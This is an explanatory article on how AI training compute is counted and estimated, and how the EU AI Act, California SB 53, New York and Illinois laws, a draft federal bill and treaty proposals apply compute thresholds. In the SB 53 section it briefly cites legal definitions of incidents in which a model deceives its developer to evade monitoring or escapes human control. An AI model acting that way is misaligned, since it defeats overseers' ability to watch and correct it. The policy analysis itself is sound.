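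The full count puts this model above the EU's threshold, though pre-training alone would not. California's threshold is ten times as high, so the model is far below it under any of these readings. If every item were ten times as large, the European method would give 1.06 × 10^26 and the likely reading of SB 53 would give 9.0 × 10^25. California's law would then apply only if synthetic data counted.

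The two laws' totals differ by less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission permits. That margin is for uncertainty in the estimate, and a provider may not use it to leave out a stage that it knows it should include. Whether to count the teacher's training is the most important choice in the table, since counting it would raise the European total to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Broad and narrow counts

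The main argument for a broad count is that the extra stages increasingly determine what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. It also guesses that OpenAI's o1 was based on GPT-4o and needed less than 10 per cent more compute. o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 for GPT-4o, though some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering. R1-Zero is firmer evidence because its base model is known.

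Adding up all FLOP only partly solves this problem, because the same amount of compute can have very different effects at different stages. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that on long tasks, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training, because a model may generate a million tokens and learn only whether it succeeded. A tenfold increase in such training could therefore add a great deal to the total but much less to the model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can still produce large gains, since learning which methods solve a problem can be far more useful than the same amount of information about ordinary text.

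A broad count also makes it harder to avoid a threshold by dividing up the work. If only the first run counted, a developer could stop just below 10^25 FLOP and call the rest fine-tuning. Both laws prevent this. However, at least on one reading, the European exclusion for teachers still lets a developer avoid the threshold by training a large teacher, keeping it in-house, and releasing a student with a count below the threshold.

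Supporters of a narrower count want a figure that developers can calculate consistently and outsiders can check. The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends leaving out recomputation and discarded versions of the model. It would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Under its rules, if a developer joins separately trained models and trains the result further, all their compute counts, but models that only work side by side in a product count separately. The brief has no rule for synthetic data or distillation.

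Synthetic data is especially hard to audit. As Erben and colleagues point out, a training example may be the only one generated or the best of a hundred, and an auditor can't tell which from the example itself. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, used 17 models, many of them closed, with unknown compute. Counting the compute used to generate data also treats companies unequally if one makes its own data and another buys similar data without knowing how much compute it took. Erben and colleagues would therefore count generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model in training, as in reinforcement learning, and could not easily be reused for another model.

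They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. That seems too generous. In the imaginary model, reinforcement learning makes up 13 per cent of the SB 53 count, so the developer could leave it out entirely, although it may be the stage that improves the model most.

Developers can follow the Commission's broader rule for synthetic data when they generate the data on their own chips, because they can log the tokens and know the size of the model. They can count a teacher's forward passes in the same way, so there is little practical reason to leave them out. Counting the teacher's training is harder to justify. One teacher may have many students, and if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, adding that compute to each student's total would put even a one-billion-parameter student above 10^25.

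Developers can make either count possible by recording, for each stage, the number of tokens generated, the number used in training and the active parameters of every model involved. A regulator given only a combined total cannot remove the stages that its law excludes or add the ones that the developer left out.

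## Estimating undisclosed models and forecasting training compute

An operation count requires active parameters and training tokens, and a hardware estimate requires chip-hours. Most leading developers publish none of these for their best models, so outsiders infer training compute from indirect evidence. Their estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and sometimes by much more. Researchers still use them to measure how fast training compute grows and to forecast how many models will pass a legal threshold.

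### Indirect evidence

Companies often announce how many chips a cluster has, and sometimes when a run began and ended. The hardware formula then gives a rough total. If a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for between 60 and 130 days, at 30 to 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the run uses between 1.5 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips can be the least reliable input, because a company may use part of the cluster for experiments or for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way, from second-hand reports about the hardware and dates.

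If a developer reveals what a training run cost, dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours it used. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined the known training cost with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway.

The price and speed of a finished model are also evidence of its size. A model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic for each token it generates, and the chips must fetch more weights from memory, so it costs more to run and tends to be slower. An analyst who assumes a profit margin and a level of chip utilisation can estimate the number of active parameters, N, from the price. The analyst still needs the number of training tokens, D, and usually gets it by assuming a ratio r of tokens to active parameters. Then D = rN, and 6ND becomes 6rN². Because N is squared, overestimating the model's size by 50 per cent overestimates its training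 compute by 125 per cent.

Benchmark scores allow an estimate of training compute even when the hardware and model size are unknown. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median of these values.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute is known, by hiding those values and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

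| Hidden model | Known compute | Estimate from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is less than twice the true value, but it puts the model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The benchmark method also assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into performance as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. If the developer has found better algorithms since then, the method overestimates compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, because the method would probably have overestimated its compute. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning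 models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they reason when answering.

When none of this is available, analysts compare the model with the developer's earlier models or with competitors' models. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Opus 4 was larger and might have been comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. It inferred a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 1.5 × 10^26. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.0 × 10^26, which is equal to California's threshold.

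### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database is the main public source of training compute estimates. If a developer reports a total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise it counts operations where it can, uses hardware details where it can't, and turns to benchmark scores when both are scarce. Each entry has one of three confidence labels, which Epoch AI defines as 90 per cent intervals:

| Label | Margin | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
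|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI's confidence label describes the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures. An estimate can be labelled Confident even if it relies on an assumed utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry.

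Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, with slightly different labels. The version with entries up to about mid-2025 has 33 models, of which nine are "high-precision", 14 are "low-precision" and 10 are "speculative". Eight of the speculative ones, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers have enough chips. It thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

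The list does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately. The database also records fine-tuning compute in its own column, so its main compute figure can be lower than the cumulative total that a law requires.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. Epoch AI used comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and recorded 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

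The list does not give the inputs behind this range, but plausible inputs produce a similar result. The table assumes a cost of $20 million to $80 million and a price of $2 to $4 per H100-hour. The peak speed ranges from the chip's 16-bit rate to its 8-bit rate because Anthropic has not disclosed which number format it used. The middle column is halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale.

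| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $4.00 | $2.83 | $2.00 |
| Chip-hours | 5 million | 14 million | 40 million |
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 1,399 | 1,979 |
| Share of peak achieved | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The low and high totals differ by a factor of 27. Both are unlikely, because each requires all four inputs to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent, their logarithms can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The four inputs are uncertain by factors of 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 1.29 around their middle values, which gives a combined factor of 2.4 and a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This range has the same lower end as Epoch AI's and a somewhat lower upper end.

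Cost widens this range more than any other input. A more precise price per chip-hour would barely narrow it while "a few tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 80 million. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the final run or includes failed attempts.

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Sonnet 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and that future models would be much bigger, according to an update by Mollick that Willison (2025) reproduces. This statement rules out the highest values for Sonnet 3.7. It also gave good reason to expect that later Claude models would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

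### Anthropic's disclosure as a test

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate such estimates were. Sam McCandlish made a partial check possible on 4 December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. These models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (*Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026). IT之家 reported that McCandlish also said people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

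One earlier estimate that now looks too high came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong. In a comment under backslashN's post, Nesov recalls having guessed that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess relied partly on what Anthropic charges for the model and the profit margin this implies. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered both the assumed size and the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters:

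| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens implied | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute by 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The estimate fell by a factor of four. The smaller model has only 31 per cent fewer parameters, but it accounts for about half of the change on a logarithmic scale because size appears in the formula twice. Nesov chose the revised figures to fit the disclosure, so they are not independent confirmation.

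The comparison with Epoch AI is less direct because its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is for Opus 4, a 2025 model, and McCandlish spoke only about 2026. If several later Opus models took less than 10^26, the figure for Opus 4 was probably too high. The lower half of Epoch AI's range would still be consistent with the disclosure, as would the lower part of the much wider interval that the label "speculative" allows.

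The disclosure is limited as a test in other ways too. McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the ones above 10^26. Nesov thinks these may include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. A limit of 10^26 also gives only the minimum size of an overestimate. If a model that outsiders put at 3 × 10^26 is below the limit, they overestimated it at least threefold, but it could have been tenfold.

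Anthropic's figure includes post-training, but McCandlish did not specify whether it also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train an earlier model whose weights were reused. Both can count under the European Commission's rules, so a model that Anthropic puts just below 10^26 might be above it by the Commission's method.

A correction for Claude does not necessarily apply to other companies' models. McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to competitors' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, outsiders may have overestimated Claude's training compute while estimating other models' correctly.

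A company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, and outsiders who rely on it could easily guess too high. According to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. If all of that had gone on H100s at $2.50 an hour, running at 40 per cent of peak, the chips would have performed 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have used less than 2 per cent of that, leaving the rest for customers, experiments and other models.

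### Fitting a growth rate

Training compute C tends to grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so its logarithm follows a roughly straight line, log₁₀ C = a + bt, where t is the date in years. The line is fitted by choosing a and b to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the line and the estimates. The annual growth factor is then 10^b.

Three models are enough to show the calculation: GPT-3 in May 2020 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), GPT-4 in March 2023 (2.1 × 10^25) and Grok-3 in February 2025 (4.6 × 10^26). The best-fit line for the base-10 logarithm of compute against release date has a slope of 0.67 per year, so compute grew by a factor of about 4.7 a year. Researchers use many more models and have to decide which ones to include. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its database defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute at its release.

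Growth at the frontier was faster in the 2010s. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI later found that growth at the frontier had slowed to match the overall trend. It also tested whether a sudden acceleration, a break in the trend or ever-faster growth fitted the data better than a constant rate. It found no robust evidence for any of them, although it could not rule out an acceleration.

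Epoch AI's forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. Multiplying three components roughly reproduces this rate. Investment in the largest cluster has grown about threefold a year, the computing speed bought per dollar about 1.3-fold, and the length of the longest runs about 1.13-fold. Their product is 4.4.

More recent growth is hard to measure because few developers disclose training details. If compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level, the largest run in December 2026 would have taken about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI has documented is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either growth at the frontier has slowed sharply or the largest runs are undisclosed, and there isn't enough public data to tell which.

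An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If all three figures in the example were three times too high, correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope. If only the figure for Grok-3 were three times too high, correcting it would reduce the annual growth factor from 4.7 to 3.8. Overestimates are likely to be concentrated among recent models, because developers disclosed more about older ones.

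### Chips, power and money

Training compute can keep growing at the rate fitted to past models only if developers can get enough chips, electricity and money. Sales data for AI chips are a useful check because they do not depend on what developers disclose about their models.

According to Josh You, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Emberson estimates that the total stock of chips has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Li puts the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

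If the training compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of that capacity rises 1.77-fold each year, assuming runs stay the same length. A share of 2 per cent would grow to 35 per cent after five years and to more than the world's entire capacity after seven. Longer runs would only delay reaching this limit.

Chip supply does not yet prevent much larger training runs. According to Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That many H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days, would perform 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the supply is concentrated in the US, which has received 72 per cent of global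 AI compute since 2022, while China has received about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Electricity is a tighter constraint. The power needed to train frontier models has doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. A run of 10^28 FLOP lasting 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would need 2.9 million H100s and, with servers and cooling included, about 4 gigawatts. Newer chips would need less power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

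Epoch AI also used power demand to check its May 2025 forecast. An early version implied more electricity use in 2030 than seemed realistic, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster that year from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Even at the lower cost, training would need about 50 gigawatts, half the capacity Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres in the world.

Spending has so far kept up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. Much of this money pays for running finished models, so only part of it supports larger training runs.

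### How many models will pass each threshold

Two forecasts from 2025 convert these trends into numbers of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) project developers' total training compute, divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and count the models above each threshold. They use growth rates of 3.4-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which compound to increases of 39-fold and 250-fold over three years, so the forecast ranges are wide.

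| Threshold | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 51–119 models | 103–306 models |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12–38 models | 45–148 models |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Under that threshold, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

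Epoch AI projects the compute of the largest training run instead of total training compute, assumes that other models will be spread below it much as they were from 2010 to 2024, and samples future models from the resulting distribution. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch AI also projected about 10 models by 2027 in a conservative scenario, where investment stalls once the clusters under construction are finished, and about 80 in an aggressive scenario, where investment booms. Using the spread of model sizes from a single unusual past year can change the count by up to a factor of two.

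The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but they count slightly different things. Epoch AI includes only notable models, meaning ones that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3.

Nobody has published a complete count for late 2026. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 about 27 months after GPT-4's release. At the same average pace, the total would reach about 55 by the end of 2026, just inside Kumar and Manning's range. A faster pace would put it further inside.

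The forecast for 10^26 is harder to reconcile with public evidence. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have figures above 10^26 on the list, and the figure for Opus 4 is now doubtful. Even with Grok 4, a later addition, the count is far below the forecast minimum of 12. Undisclosed models from OpenAI, Google and others could close the gap, but McCandlish's statement means Anthropic, one of the leading developers, contributed fewer such models than many analysts had assumed.

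### Effective compute

Raw compute is an incomplete guide to future capabilities because algorithms improve. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation is worth two of the old ones. Forecasters account for this with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The efficiency is relative to a reference date or model. For example, Kimi K3 has a 2.5-fold saving over Kimi K2, so a K3 run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP relative to K2.

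Annual growth rates multiply in the same way. If raw compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.8-fold. Epoch AI cites estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With the same growth in raw compute, effective compute would grow between 570-fold and 14,500-fold over three years.

Forecasters of AI capabilities usually project raw compute and efficiency separately, multiply them to get effective compute, and predict future models' capabilities from the past relationship between effective compute and performance. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) provides the raw compute projections for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It starts from chip production, then estimates how many chips each company will get and how the company will use them. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow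 about 2.25-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.6-fold growth Li reports.

The efficiency multiplier varies with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but a factor of 4 at 10^25. A researcher who measured the gain on small models would greatly underestimate it for large ones. Someone who compared only the largest models would credit algorithms with a gain that depended on first having more compute.

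The multiplier also depends on the measure of performance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not reflect reinforcement learning. An efficiency estimate based on loss therefore misses improvements in later training. An estimate based on benchmark scores includes them, but better methods are then hard to separate from extra post-training compute.

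### A threefold overestimate

Suppose estimates for six undisclosed models are 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.8, 4.6 and 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and all are three times too high. The true values are 0.40, 0.50, 0.67, 0.93, 1.5 and 3.0 × 10^26. An analyst would count six models above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when there are only two, because the other four estimates are less than three times the threshold.

If the data behind Kumar and Manning's forecast had the same error, correcting it would roughly halve their 2026 count of models above 10^26. The midpoints of their ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 78 models above 10^25 and 21 above 10^26, so the count falls by a factor of 3.7 when the threshold is ten times as high. If every figure is three times too high, only models with an estimate above 3 × 10^26 actually exceed 10^26. At the same rate of decline, there would be about 12 of them instead of 21,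 and probably fewer, since models become scarcer close to the frontier. The error would have less effect on the forecast date for crossing a threshold. When compute grows 4.6-fold a year, it triples in just under nine months, so the forecast date would be too early by about that long.

The effect on estimated algorithmic progress depends on which models are overestimated. Suppose a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 have the same benchmark score, and outsiders estimate their training compute at 9 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer model seems to need a tenth of the compute, which over two years is an improvement of √10, or about 3.2 times, per year.

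| Estimate that is three times too high | True reduction in compute | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10-fold | 3.2 times |
| Newer model only | 30-fold | 5.5 times |
| Older model only | 3.3-fold | 1.8 times |
| Both | 10-fold | 3.2 times |

An error in estimating one model's compute can therefore move the result across almost the whole range of published estimates, from 1.8 to 5.3. Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores are no use for this calculation, because they are already based on an assumed relationship between compute and performance. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them.

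The second row is closest to what McCandlish described. Claude's performance is known from tests, so if its newest models took less compute than outsiders thought, better algorithms or data must explain more of their improvement. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and argued that regulators should therefore look beyond the size of single training runs.

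## Applying the legal thresholds to an estimate

Whether an estimate of training compute has legal consequences depends on where the developer offers the model and, under some laws, on the developer's revenue. As of December 2026, the EU has three compute thresholds and California has one. New York and Illinois will apply the same threshold as California from 1 January 2027.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What it triggers |
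|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | EU | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks |
| One third of the original model's training compute | EU, for a company that modifies another company's model | The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model |
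| 10^26 operations | California, and from 2027 New York and Illinois | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same three states | The developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it |

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the think tank CSIS, the order's 10^26 threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

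### Duties under the EU thresholds

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech generates text, but the European Commission does not consider it general-purpose because it can do only one narrow kind of task. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence and publishes its weights and details of its architecture and use, only the last two duties apply.

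This exemption no longer applies above 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Under the one-third rule, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage the risks itself.

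When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. This fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary limit is 10^24 and the fallback is 3.3 × 10^22, thirty times lower.

The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

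### The three state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The statute also gives duties to smaller frontier developers, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers that pass both tests. Smaller developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

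Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

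New York's governor signed a first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier text of the bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million, and included a separate test for distilled models. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions instead. Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares the three states' laws, and its last column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

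| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Already | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework for large developers | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

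In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that trains one of those models further could become one, because all three laws count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

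### Anthropic's federal bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). It would also let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports.

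David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold, writing that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the level of leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

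The factor of 100 is higher than public evidence supports. It is correct only if leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, but the largest documented training run, for Grok 4, took about half that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so for them the factor is less than 10.

The concern about smaller companies has more support. On H100s running at 40 per cent of peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost around $18 million at $2.50 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already afford that. If computing speed per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the same run will cost less than $5 million in five years. A revenue test like the one in the state laws could exempt small companies from the most expensive duties without raising the compute threshold. And developers that offer their models in Europe already have to compare their training compute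 with 10^25 FLOP.

Safety advocates criticised the draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

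### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposed international agreements differ much more in their thresholds, and several would prohibit training above them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

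| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^19 |
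| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^20 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list no cluster limit for *Toward a Global Regime*, so the table uses that paper's own example. The other four proposals deal mainly with verification and do not specify thresholds.

A ban above 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Apertus 70B, while no documented model exceeds 10^27 FLOP. A lower threshold is also harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips. At 40 per cent of peak throughput, 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 H100s.

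According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them, because the cooling equipment is distinctive. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has ordinary air-conditioning units. They conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known ones.

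### What a provider must do under EU law

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model passes the threshold. Developers allocate chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. A developer planning to train 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens can calculate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the plan. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if the run will not reach 10^25 FLOP for months.

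If the planned total is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and after release. A model released after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would cross the threshold if its provider later added 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

The provider may use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The European Commission expects the provider to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider made it, including any approximations. Providers submit notifications through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents.

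The threshold applies to a provider's best estimate, regardless of the 30 per cent margin. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, even though the true value could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An error within the margin can change whether a model meets the threshold only if the estimate is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. Within that range, a provider has good reason to measure its inputs more carefully.

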